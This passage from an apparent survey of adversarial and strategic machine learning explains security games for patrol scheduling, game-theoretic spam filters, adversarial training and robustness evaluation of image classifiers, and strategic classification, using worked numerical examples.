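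A related system, IRIS, assigns armed marshals to flights for the US Federal Air Marshals Service. The task is harder because each marshal must fly a tour that returns to its starting point and fits their location and working hours. By 2011 the Transportation Security Administration was also testing a system called GUARDS for possible use at more than 400 airports, and others were developing one for Coast Guard patrols.

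Agencies adopted these systems, which shows that they found the model usable. Adoption is much weaker evidence that the schedules prevent attacks, because attacks on airports are rare with or without them.

### If the attacker cannot see the plan

ARMOR is designed for attackers who watch the defender before they attack. Some attackers will not do this, because surveillance takes resources and is risky, and some measures, such as undercover officers, are hard to observe. The defender then has to choose between the plan that is best against an observer and a Nash equilibrium plan. In the game of Up and Down, the wrong choice cut the leader's payoff to 0.5.

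Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in many security games the defender does not have to choose between planning for commitment and planning for simultaneous play. If a patrol that can cover a set of targets can always cover any subset of it instead, then every plan that is best under commitment is also a Nash equilibrium plan for the defender.

The proof starts with simultaneous play. Whichever target the attacker chooses, more coverage there helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Korzhyk and colleagues use this to show that the defender's Nash plans are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. These plans don't depend on the defender's own payoffs, so they would be the same if the game were zero-sum.

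If a plan leaves the attacker with more than this minimum, the defender has enough resources to cover each of the attacker's favourite targets a little more heavily without making any other target more attractive than they are. The attacker would still choose among the same favourites, and the defender would do better whichever one is attacked, so the original plan was not the best under commitment.

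They also showed that when there are several Nash equilibria, any equilibrium strategy for the defender and any equilibrium strategy for the attacker together form an equilibrium. The defender therefore does not have to worry about choosing the wrong one, although the defender's payoff may still depend on which equilibrium strategy the attacker uses.

The airport meets the condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers one place at a time, but air marshals do not, because they have to fly whole tours. This can cause problems with just one marshal, for example when flights A and B form one tour and flights C and D another.

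| Flight attacked | Defender's payoff (covered / uncovered) | Attacker's payoff (covered / uncovered) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
| B | −2 / −3 | 3 / 4 |
| C or D | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

In this artificial example, the defender would much rather face an attack on A than one on B. If the attacker can observe the plan, the marshal should fly the A–B tour only half the time. The attacker then expects 3.5 from either flight and, assuming it breaks ties in the defender's favor, attacks A, which gives the defender 9.5. Any more coverage would lead the attacker to choose B, because a marshal on board lowers the attacker's payoff by 3 at A and only 1 at B.

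If the attacker cannot observe the plan, sending the marshal on the C–D tour is pointless, since nobody would attack C or D. The marshal always flies A–B, the attacker prefers B, and the defender gets −2. Here the order of moves changes both the plan and the result, because the defender cannot protect B without protecting A too.

In principle, a marshal could fly one leg of the tour as an ordinary passenger. But the marshal would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking on that leg, and the attacker would have to believe that commitment.

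Korzhyk and colleagues also tested how often such conflicts arise in games that violate the condition. The commitment plan failed to be a Nash plan in only a tiny fraction of the games when the attacker struck a single target, but in a relatively large number when the attacker could strike several at once.

### Filters and senders that choose at the same time

A spam filter involves far more choices than a patrol. The operator sets a weight for each of thousands of words, and the senders decide what to do with every message. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) modeled this problem as a game in which both sides choose at once, and asked when the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

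Write each message in the training data as a list of numbers $x_i$ that record which words it contains, with label $y_i = 1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. A filter with weights $w$ gives the message a score $w \cdot x_i$ and blocks it if the score is positive. Brückner and colleagues combine all senders, honest ones included, into a single player who replaces each message $x_i$ by an altered version $\dot x_i$. In the version they call Nash logistic regression, with every message counted equally, the operator minimises

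$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w\cdot \dot x_i}\right) + \frac{\rho_o}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

and the senders minimise

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \log\left(1 + e^{\,w\cdot \dot x_i}\right) + \frac{\rho_s}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert \dot x_i - x_i\rVert^2.$$

The operator's sum grows when messages score on the wrong side of zero. The other term in the operator's cost is a *regulariser*, a penalty on large weights that guards against overfitting. The senders' sum grows with the score of any message, spam or not, because no sender wants their mail blocked. The senders' cost also includes the manipulation cost, which rises with the square of the change. A large $\rho_s$ penalises disguise heavily. The game is not zero-sum, since both players want legitimate mail to arrive.

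For these payoffs there is exactly one equilibrium if

$$\rho_o\,\rho_s \geq 1.$$

The operator's penalty $\rho_o$ must be at least 1/8 when $\rho_s = 8$ and at least 2 when $\rho_s = 1/2$. When disguise is easy, future spam may look very different from the training data, so the operator should not give any word a large weight based on that data.

The general theorem allows other payoffs under certain conditions. Both players' losses must be smooth and convex, with the same curvature at every score. The two penalties together must be large enough, as above. Unless both players give each message the same weight, the penalty for disguising one message must not depend on what happens to the others. Brückner and colleagues call the curvature condition a crucial restriction because without it the game may have several equilibria.

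That would be a serious problem when neither side can see the other's choice. The operator might set the filter for one equilibrium while the senders write their messages for another, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. The theorem of Korzhyk and colleagues rules out this mismatch in security games, but it does not apply to filters.

The uniqueness result has an unusual history. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, had published an earlier version, and Kanzow then found a flaw in the proof. It split a matrix into two parts, showed that the eigenvalues of each part had positive real parts, and concluded that the sum had the property it needed. This does not follow. The matrices

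$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 10\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 10 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

have only the eigenvalue 1, yet their sum has the eigenvalues 12 and −8. The 2012 paper gives the corrected theorem. Its condition is sufficient but probably stricter than necessary: in tests on real email, repeated runs from random starting points still found the same equilibrium when $\rho_o\rho_s$ was as low as a quarter of the required value. When it was much lower, some runs failed to settle or ended at different equilibria.

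### What the simultaneous game was worth on real email

Brückner and colleagues tested their filters on four collections of email. The largest held 169,612 messages that an email provider collected between 2007 and 2010. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages and scored it by the *F-measure*, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. A perfect filter scores 1.

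In one experiment, an algorithm simulated the senders by altering the mail as the equilibrium predicts. The baseline was ordinary logistic regression, which uses the operator's formula but takes the messages as they are.

| Email collection | Unaltered mail: ordinary / Nash | Altered mail: ordinary / Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 / 0.924 | 0.912 / 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 / 0.984 | 0.958 / 0.976 |
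| Private mail | 0.961 / 0.944 | 0.903 / 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 (a public test set) | 0.980 / 0.979 | 0.955 / 0.961 |

The Nash filter did better on altered mail and slightly worse on unaltered mail. On the provider's mail, an operator who prepared for an attack would have lost 0.033 if it never came and gained only 0.013 if it did. As in the Ling-Spam test, the simulated opponent was the one the filter was built to face.

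Brückner and colleagues avoided this weakness in another experiment by training the filters on old messages and testing them on later ones in order of arrival, so that real senders had made the changes in the mail. They divided the later mail in each collection into 20 periods, which gave 80 comparisons between any two filters. Nash logistic regression was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 of these and significantly worse in 5. A Nash version of the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, beat the ordinary version 65 times and lost twice.

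The advantage was small on the TREC collection, which covers only a few months. It also shrank as the number of training messages grew, and training could take up to 150 times as long. The results are still encouraging, but they do not show that anticipating the spammers caused the advantage. Email changes over several years for many reasons, and a more cautious filter may perform better whatever the reason.

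The operator has to choose a value for $\rho_s$, which represents how much senders lose by disguising their messages, and the experiments also showed that this is difficult in practice. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate $\rho_s$ from the most recent training messages. Its value made almost no difference to performance on those messages, although it mattered on later mail, so they settled on fixed values that had generally worked well. An operator with plenty of recent email may therefore still be unable to learn from it how far spammers are prepared to go.

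### The filter as leader

If senders can see the filter, the operator should treat them as followers. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, gave the operator the first move, with cost functions of the same form. The result is a *bilevel problem*, an optimisation problem with another one inside it. For every set of weights the operator considers, the inner problem must be solved to find the senders' best response before the operator's cost can be calculated.

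Bilevel problems are hard in general. Even if every cost and constraint is linear, they are NP-hard. Brückner and Scheffer simplified theirs by looking closely at what a sender would do. A sender cares only about the message's score and the size of the change. The cheapest way to lower the score is to move the message directly against the weights, because a move in any other direction includes changes that cost something and do not affect the score. The best response therefore has the form

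$$\dot x_i = x_i + \tau_i w,$$

with a single unknown number $\tau_i$ for each message. If the senders' loss is $\ell$ and all messages count equally, this number satisfies

$$\tau_i = -\frac{1}{\rho_s}\,\ell'\left(w\cdot x_i + \tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2\right).$$

The inner problem is now one equation per message, and standard software can solve the resulting problem. The software finds a solution that no small change can improve, though a better one may exist.

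In the simplest case, the senders' loss is the score itself, so $\ell' = 1$ and $\tau_i = -1/\rho_s$, and every score falls by $\lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_s$. With $\rho_s = 8$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 4$, scores fall by 0.5. If the operator doubles all the weights, scores fall by 2. In the simultaneous game, the operator takes the altered messages as given when choosing the weights, whereas an operator who moves first also accounts for the extra disguise that larger weights will provoke.

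For this simple loss, the game is equivalent to an existing method, the support vector machine with uneven margins, which keeps spam further from the boundary than legitimate mail. A designer could have arrived at the same filter without game theory, by reasoning that spam varies more than legitimate mail. This is another reason to be careful about attributing the filters' success to strategic foresight.

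Brückner and Scheffer compared several filters on the same four collections, again with 80 comparisons per pair. Their main Stackelberg filter assumes that the senders have the same logistic loss as in the simultaneous game. A worst-case version assumes that the senders want to hurt the operator as much as possible. The table counts significant wins and losses for the filter in each row.

| | Ordinary support vector machine | Ordinary logistic regression | Nash filter | Worst-case Stackelberg filter |
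|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg filter, logistic loss | 69–6 | 57–5 | 16–14 | 48–9 |
| Nash filter | 72–0 | 72–0 | – | 57–2 |
| Worst-case Stackelberg filter | 50–8 | 29–0 | 2–57 | – |

The Stackelberg and Nash filters performed almost equally well. In 50 of the 80 comparisons the difference was not significant, and the rest split 16 to 14. The assumption about what the senders wanted seems to have mattered much more than the order of moves. The worst-case filter also had the operator moving first, but it did much worse than both filters that gave the senders aims of their own. This comparison is imperfect because the worst-case filter breaks the conditions of the simplified method and needed a different one. Still, the result agrees with the three-target example, where planning for a spiteful attacker wasted much of the defender's advantage.

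The predicted disguises were plausible too. With $\rho_s = 16$, senders in the Stackelberg model added about 10 words to each spam message and removed about 12, but changed less than one word in the average legitimate message. The model allows honest senders to alter their mail, but they rarely do because the filter already lets most of it through.

### Which order fits which case

Spammers can send test messages through a filter before they start a campaign, so the filter's operator may be the leader even without publishing anything. Brückner and Scheffer give this as a reason to prefer the Stackelberg model to their earlier simultaneous one. The Stackelberg model overstates what the spammer knows, since neither email providers nor credit card companies publish full details of their defences, but an operator may prefer to overestimate the spammer than to underestimate him. The simultaneous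 game is more accurate when testing is impossible or too risky, as it may be for an attacker who gets only one attempt.

A simultaneous game also requires more of the opponent. A follower only has to observe the leader's strategy and respond to it, while an opponent in a simultaneous game has to know the decision maker's payoffs, work out the equilibrium from them, and trust the decision maker to do the same. Korzhyk and colleagues think these requirements are much harder to justify in practice, and suggest that this may be why the deployed patrol systems use commitment. In both models the opponent calculates perfectly, an assumption that behavioural models of attackers relax.

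Some researchers have reversed the order and let the adversary commit first. Brückner and Scheffer find this odd, because a learner who already knows how the data will change has only an ordinary fitting problem to solve. The reversed order makes more sense when an operator can retrain a spam filter faster than spammers can rewrite their messages, and so always moves second.

Published rules for loans or university places fit the leader's role better than spam filters do, because no single applicant is important enough for the institution to change the rule in response. Applicants need not know the institution's aims, but the institution has to know what applicants want and how much money or effort they need to change their features. It may learn very little about either from records that predate the rule.

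## Adversarial robustness: protection against the worst input

An institution that knows little about its subjects' goals or manipulation costs can still prepare for the most harmful changes they could make. *Adversarial robustness* is accuracy when an opponent can alter every input, within a limit, in the way that most harms the prediction. The limit replaces the manipulation cost, since the opponent can make any change within it at no cost but cannot exceed it.

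Write $\ell(f(x), y)$ for the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the output of the classifier $f$ on the input $x$ fits the correct label $y$. In the simplest case it is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The decision maker then solves

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right].$$

For a given classifier and a given case, the maximum is the greatest loss that any change $\delta$ no larger than $\varepsilon$ can cause. The expectation averages this worst loss over all cases, and the decision maker chooses the classifier with the lowest average. For images, the limit usually applies to each pixel value separately. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the adversary may make every pixel lighter or darker by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and white.

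### Small changes that fool image classifiers

Most researchers use the term *adversarial example* for an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and co-authors described such examples for neural networks, the layered models behind most image recognition. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the best-known case, in which noise too faint to see changes a classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues trained a simple network that classified 99% of handwritten digits correctly before a quick attack and 62% after it.

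A linear classifier shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose it decides by the sign of a score $w \cdot x$. To lower the score as much as possible, the adversary moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. With 3,000 pixel values, weights of size 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the score falls by 9, although each pixel value contributes only 0.003. Neural networks are not linear, so this is only part of the explanation, and Mangal and colleagues thought in 2023 that a full one was still out of reach.

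### Training on attacked inputs

Neural networks have no such formula for the worst change, so developers search for it. In *adversarial training*, they attack the network during training and update it to give the correct answers on the attacked inputs. Aleksander Mądry and co-authors developed the standard version.

The developer takes a batch of images with their correct labels. For each image, an attack algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each pixel were slightly lighter or darker. It moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit, and repeats this perhaps ten times. This inner attack is called *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. In the outer update, the developer holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on them. The attack on the next batch uses the updated network.

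The objective describes a zero-sum game, because the adversary maximises the same loss that the decision maker minimises. As Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, point out, this opponent gains from every error, whatever its type. The spammer in the 2004 game gained nothing when the filter blocked a legitimate message, whereas this adversary would gain as much from that as from a delivered advertisement. The fact that someone can turn a panda into a gibbon does not explain why anyone would want to. (Training against opponents with narrower motives needs only a different inner attack.)

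### The lending example in the worst case

In the lending example, applicants could raise their scores by up to 0.25. Suppose instead that an adversary may shift each score by up to 0.25 in either direction. Then every deterministic classifier, which always gives the same score the same decision, has an error of at least 50%.

To prove this, pair each unqualified applicant, whose score $x$ is below 0.5, with the qualified applicant whose score is $x + 0.5$. The adversary can move the unqualified applicant anywhere from $x - 0.25$ to $x + 0.25$, and the qualified one anywhere from $x + 0.25$ to $x + 0.75$. Both ranges contain $x + 0.25$. If the lender accepts that score, the adversary can get the unqualified applicant accepted. If the lender refuses it, the adversary can get the qualified applicant refused. The lender therefore errs on at least one member of every pair. The pairs cover the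 whole population and scores are uniform, so the error is at least 50%.

For example, applicants at 0.3 and 0.8 can both end up at 0.55, where the lender cannot tell them apart. Randomizing the decision there does not help, because the two error probabilities still add up to at least 1.

Refusing everyone also has an error of 50%, and so does any threshold $t$ between 0.25 and 0.75. The adversary can push a share $0.75 - t$ of the population wrongly above the threshold and a share $t - 0.25$ wrongly below it, and these shares add up to one half. Under the worst-case criterion, the lender therefore has no reason to prefer a threshold of 0.5 to refusing everyone. At 0.5, half of the errors are qualified applicants whose scores the adversary has lowered, although no applicant would lower their own score.

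The result depends on the two groups lying close together. If unqualified applicants all scored below 0.2 and qualified ones above 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 would make no errors under any shift of 0.25. Mangal and colleagues argue more generally that a classifier can in theory be both accurate and robust when differently labelled cases are far enough apart, contrary to the common belief that robustness must reduce accuracy. They consider such separation realistic for many tasks.

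### What robustness has cost on images

Networks trained to resist attack have so far lost considerable accuracy on unaltered images. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with an attack limit of 8/255. Ehrenberg and colleagues trained ResNet18, a modest network, in two ways. After ordinary training, it classified 93.1% of unaltered images correctly. After adversarial training, it classified 79.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.5% under attack. They described the loss of ordinary accuracy as a major weakness of adversarial training.

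Larger networks do better. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) tested leading models from the public leaderboard that *RobustBench* (2020) introduced. The best of them, published in 2023, classified 70.69% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. A smaller network from the same developers reached 67.31%. These figures are upper limits on the models' accuracy under attack, because a better attack might find more errors. Even on this simple task, an attacker could get wrong answers from the best of these models on at least 29% of the images. Robey and colleagues wrote that progress on the leaderboards had plateaued.

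### Training that goes round in a circle

The alternation between attack and update in adversarial training may be one source of trouble. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a game in which each side gives its best response to the other's last move. Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spam game cycled under such play, and Balcan and colleagues prove that adversarial training can also cycle, even with a linear classifier.

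In their artificial data, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 70% of the time, and the adversary cannot change it enough to matter. Another 2,000 weak features each average 0.01 in the positive class and −0.01 in the negative class. Together, these weak features identify the label almost perfectly, but the adversary may shift each by 0.02.

Suppose the classifier gives the weak features positive weights. The adversary subtracts 0.02 from each of them in the positive class, so their average becomes −0.01. A classifier trained on these altered data learns that low values indicate the positive class, and its weights turn negative. The adversary then adds 0.02 to the original values instead, the average becomes 0.03, and the next classifier's weights turn positive again. In the experiment, a classifier trained in this way classified every unaltered case correctly but was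 not robust on any of them.

The game does have an equilibrium, and every equilibrium selects the same classifier. The adversary shifts each weak feature by only 0.01, so that the feature averages zero in both classes and carries no useful information. The classifier's best response is to ignore the weak features and use the strong one, which makes it about 70% accurate with or without an attack.

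Balcan and colleagues obtained roughly this classifier by putting the formula for the worst shift into the training objective. The decision maker therefore anticipates the response, as in Brückner and Scheffer's game when the filter is chosen first.

Cycling is less of a threat in practice than in the theorem, which assumes that the classifier adapts fully to each attack before the next one. Developers usually make only a small update. When Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, alternating training with a single small step per round was about as robust as the version with the formula. Adding one step per round lowered robust accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and adding two lowered it by almost 20.

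### A loss that misleads the attacker

Robey and colleagues trace another problem to the loss function. A prediction is either right or wrong, so a tiny change to the weights or pixels usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, and gradient-based algorithms have no slope to follow. Developers therefore use a smooth substitute, or *surrogate*, usually the *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

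The surrogate is a ceiling on the error. A defender who lowers the ceiling also limits the error beneath it, but an attacker who raises the ceiling need not cause any errors. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can bring about one of two outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability of correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Cross-entropy | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | no |
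| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | yes |

An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy chooses A and fails, although B would have succeeded. Training against such attacks prepares the network for the wrong inputs.

Robey and colleagues give the attacker a different objective, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. This difference is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input. The defender still uses cross-entropy, so the two sides no longer optimise the same quantity and the game is formally non-zero-sum. The change only corrects the calculation, though, because the attacker still wants errors of every kind.

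On CIFAR-10, the new attack gave almost the same robustness estimates as AutoAttack with far fewer steps. When used for training, it mainly prevented a late decline in robustness. The best networks from ten-step PGD training and from the new method both classified about 44% of images correctly under the strong APGD attack. By the end of training, accuracy under that attack had fallen to 42.6% with PGD but was still 44.1% with the new method. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), repeats the case against the zero-sum surrogate, whose use it still calls pervasive.

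### Real attackers and small changes

A more basic criticism, which better training would not answer, is that hardly any real attacker is limited to small changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined the standard rules, under which the attacker receives a random input and may alter it only within a small numerical limit. They could not find a convincing example of a real system whose attackers had to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original.

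The favourite example was a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. But an attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and the car must cope with missing signs anyway. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it. Malware authors need a program that still works, but they don't care how closely it resembles an earlier one. The numerical limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change.

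Gilmer and colleagues tested a network by Mądry and co-authors that nobody had yet broken under the standard rules for handwritten digits. The network's accuracy fell to zero when they altered only the background and left the digit readable. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts.

An attacker can submit unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the *test set attack*. A defence that raises the error rate on unaltered inputs makes this attack easier. On Ehrenberg and colleagues' figures, it works on about one image in five against the adversarially trained network, but only one in fourteen against the ordinary one.

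Ian Goodfellow, himself one of the paper's authors, dissented on this point. He argued that attackers care about how easily and repeatably they can find an error, and that developers should weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness according to how often they expect an attack. Suppose that Ehrenberg and colleagues' ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong. If a share $q$ of inputs comes from attackers, the two networks are equally accurate when

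$$93.1\,(1-q) = 79.8\,(1-q) + 45.5\,q,$$

so adversarial training pays only if attackers send more than about 23% of the images. Goodfellow's own example, a defence called adversarial logit pairing, needed only 7.1%. That figure relied on a ten-step attack, however, and Marius Mosbach and co-authors soon showed that logit pairing can fool attacks of this type, so the real share is probably higher.

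Most defenders of the standard rules accept that the rules are unrealistic. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions, and that a precise limit on the changes makes claims testable. *RobustBench* calls robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and Mangal and colleagues call it a minimal requirement. Vorobeychik concedes that the choice of limit came largely from research habits, but defends maximum error as a proxy that has led to progress.

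The "minimal requirement" argument is persuasive when the opponent can make the small changes and would want the resulting errors. It does not apply to the lender. Every rule the lender could use fails the worst-case test, partly because the test includes applicants who lower their own scores.

The worst case is also worth studying when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while a deliberate search might find it.

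### Testing a defence against attackers who know it

A weak search for the worst input gives little evidence that a defence works. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, researchers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their developers had reported. Many of these defences had made the standard attacks fail without removing the harmful inputs. In *gradient masking*, for instance, a defence hides the slopes that an attack follows, but an attacker can still find the harmful inputs by another method.

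Carlini and colleagues therefore adopt *Kerckhoffs's principle*, a rule from cryptography that dates from 1883. The evaluator assumes that the attacker knows everything about the defence except a small secret that the defender can easily replace, such as a key or a fresh random draw. Rios Insua and colleagues point out that hardly any real attacker knows this much, except perhaps an insider. The evaluator then designs attacks for that particular defence, within the limits it is claimed to withstand. Carlini and colleagues consider it the bare minimum for a defence to survive attackers who don't know about it. The same standard applies to defences for language models, which are also vulnerable to manipulated inputs, as Mangal and colleagues noted in 2023.

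Testing a network only against the attack it was trained on can be misleading. Robey and colleagues trained one network against a simple attack that changes every pixel in a single step. At the end of training, it classified 94% of images correctly under that attack, 1.5% under ten-step PGD and none under APGD. The 94% should have aroused suspicion, because the network classified only 75% of unaltered images correctly. An attacker can always leave an image unaltered, so accuracy under the worst attack cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

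*Certification* means proving that no change within the limit can alter the decision on a particular input, which avoids the need to guess the best attack. With a lending threshold of 0.5 and shifts of up to 0.25, a certifier could certify an applicant at 0.8 but not one at 0.6. For neural networks the exact calculation is NP-complete, so practical certifiers often leave an input undecided even when no harmful change exists. The guarantee also covers only changes within the chosen limit, so it would not cover a bag placed over a stop sign.

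## Strategic classification: subjects who want a better decision

Loan applicants all want the loan, whether or not they will repay it, so they do not lower their own scores. A lender's mistake helps them only if it gets them the loan. Hardt and colleagues modeled subjects of this kind, and most later research on strategic classification starts from their model.

### Jury and Contestant

The decision maker in this model is called Jury. She publishes a classifier $f$ that gives every possible list of features either 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The decision subject, Contestant, has original features $x$, sees $f$, and may present other features $x'$ at a cost $c(x, x')$ that both players know. Contestant's payoff is

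$$f(x') - c(x, x').$$

Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance gains 2. If Jury already accepts $x$, Contestant presents $x$ unchanged. Otherwise, Contestant finds the lowest-cost features that Jury accepts and presents them if they cost less than 2. The notation $\Delta_f(x)$ refers to the features Contestant ends up presenting.

Jury's payoff is the share of cases she decides correctly,

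$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[h(x) = f(\Delta_f(x))\right],$$

where $h(x)$ is the correct label. It depends on the original features only. A household that had ten books before the admissions office published its rule still counts as a household with ten books after the parents have bought five hundred. Every change in this model is therefore gaming, and a student who really studies more falls outside it.

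Even a Jury who knew everything about the population might be unable to decide every case correctly. Hardt and colleagues call the best accuracy she could achieve the *strategic maximum*:

$$\mathrm{OPT} = \max_f \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[h(x) = f(\Delta_f(x))\right].$$

The strategic maximum is taken over all classifiers, however complicated, but it can still be low. Suppose that 60% of subjects are qualified and that changing any feature is free. Everyone then presents whatever features Jury accepts, so she can only accept everyone or reject everyone, and the strategic maximum is 60%. A classifier might still have scored perfectly on data collected before subjects began changing their features.

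In practice, the decision maker doesn't know $h$ or $D$. She knows the cost function and has a sample of old cases with their original features and correct labels. A *strategy-robust learning* algorithm uses such a sample to get close to the strategic maximum, $\mathrm{OPT}$. For every population, every true labelling and every cost function in some stated class, it must return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier whose accuracy after best responses is at least $\mathrm{OPT} - \varepsilon$. Brückner and Scheffer had defined the equilibrium of their Stackelberg filter on the training messages alone, whereas Hardt and colleagues wanted a guarantee for subjects Jury has not yet seen.

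### A threshold of 0.75

In the lending example, raising a score costs applicants 4 per unit, and they will raise it by at most 0.25. A lender who knows this can publish a threshold of 0.75.

| Original score | Qualified? | Cost of reaching 0.75 | Best response | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | no | 1.80 | stay | refused, correctly |
| 0.45 | no | 1.20 | stay | refused, correctly |
| 0.55 | yes | 0.80 | move to 0.75 | accepted, correctly |
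| 0.70 | yes | 0.20 | move to 0.75 | accepted, correctly |
| 0.80 | yes | 0 | stay | accepted, correctly |

Reaching 0.75 is worth the money only for applicants whose original score is above 0.5. These are the qualified applicants, so the error falls from 25% to zero. More generally, a lender who publishes a threshold $t$ between 0.25 and 1 accepts everyone whose original score is above $t - 0.25$, so the error is $|t - 0.75|$.

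Unlike with the threshold of 0.5, the lender has no reason to go back on this one. A quarter of all applicants still gather at the threshold, but now they are all qualified, so refusing them would only create errors. They do bear the burden of raising their scores, which the lender's old rule would not have required.

Against an adversary who could shift each score by up to 0.25, every deterministic rule had an error of at least 50%. Applicants here can shift their scores by the same amount, so the difference in error must come from the direction in which they move. The adversary could make applicants at 0.3 and 0.8 look alike only by lowering the higher score, and a real applicant at 0.8 has no reason to do that. If two applicants can move equally far and both want to go up, the one who started ahead can always stay ahead, and the lender can allow for the rise by raising the threshold. A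 threshold of 0.75 makes no mistakes about real applicants, but it would misclassify half of the population against the adversary, who would push every qualified applicant below it.

The solution relies on all applicants being able to raise their scores by the same amount, and on the lender knowing that amount. If some applicants could raise their scores more easily than others, errors would return.

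### Costs that reduce many features to one number

The lender had a single score to deal with. Hardt and colleagues show that a classifier with many features can be just as simple to choose if the manipulation cost has the right form. They call a cost function *separable* if it is

$$c(x, x') = \max\{0,\; c_2(x') - c_1(x)\}$$

for some functions $c_1$ and $c_2$, with a further condition that everybody has at least one free option. In the most natural case the two functions are the same function $g$, which gives the cost of each state however the subject reached it. A household with 50 books that wants to have 100 pays $g(100) - g(50)$, the price of the extra books, and getting rid of books is free.

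Suppose an admissions office counts music certificates as well as books, and each book costs 0.01 and each certificate 0.5. A household with 100 books and no certificates has a cost score of 1, as does one with two certificates and no books. Under a separable cost, either household can turn into the other at zero cost, as if the family could sell its books at full price to pay for the lessons.

Suppose Jury publishes any rule, and let $s$ be the lowest cost score among the features it accepts. A Contestant with original features $x$ gets in exactly when $g(x) > s - 2$, so the rule affects who gets in only through $s$. Jury can therefore replace the rule with "accept anyone who presents a cost score of at least $s$" and make the same decisions. This means she only has to search for the best value of $s$, rather than search over all possible classifiers.

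This also explains why Hardt and colleagues' algorithm is fast even if the true labelling $h$ comes from a class that is computationally hard to learn, a result they found surprising. Subjects with equal cost scores can take on each other's features at no cost, so no published rule could use differences in $h$ among them, and the algorithm does not need to learn those differences. But the algorithm's accuracy is guaranteed only relative to the strategic maximum, which may itself be low. If books predict success at school and music certificates do not, an office that faces these costs cannot use that fact.

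### Finding the threshold in old records

The algorithm works on the old cases in four steps.

1. Compute the cost score of each case's original features.
2. For each case, take the highest threshold that this subject would still pay to reach. These are the candidates, together with one that rejects everybody.
3. For each candidate, count how many of the old cases Jury would get wrong if all of them had responded to it.
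4. Publish the candidate with the fewest errors.

Suppose the lender's records contain four applicants, with scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70, of whom only the last is qualified. The candidate thresholds are 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95. Ties aside, they produce three, two, one and no errors, and refusing everybody produces one. The algorithm picks 0.95, which is too high, because the records contain nobody between 0.45 and 0.70. With a hundred records, the lowest qualified score would typically be about 0.51, so the algorithm would publish a threshold of about 0.76, with an error of about 1%.

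Hardt and colleagues prove that $m$ records are enough if

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m+1)}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{8m}} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{8}.$$

By this formula, about 400,000 records are enough to come within 10 percentage points of the strategic maximum with 95% probability. The lender needs far fewer, since the bound has to hold for every population, so the figure is not practical advice on sample size. The formula does show that the requirement depends on neither the number of features nor the complexity of $h$.

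A stronger version covers decision makers who reuse the same data. A school board might first predict academic success and later use the same records to look for good basketball players. If one sample has to serve a whole class of such targets, its size must grow with the complexity of that class.

### Costs that run in both directions

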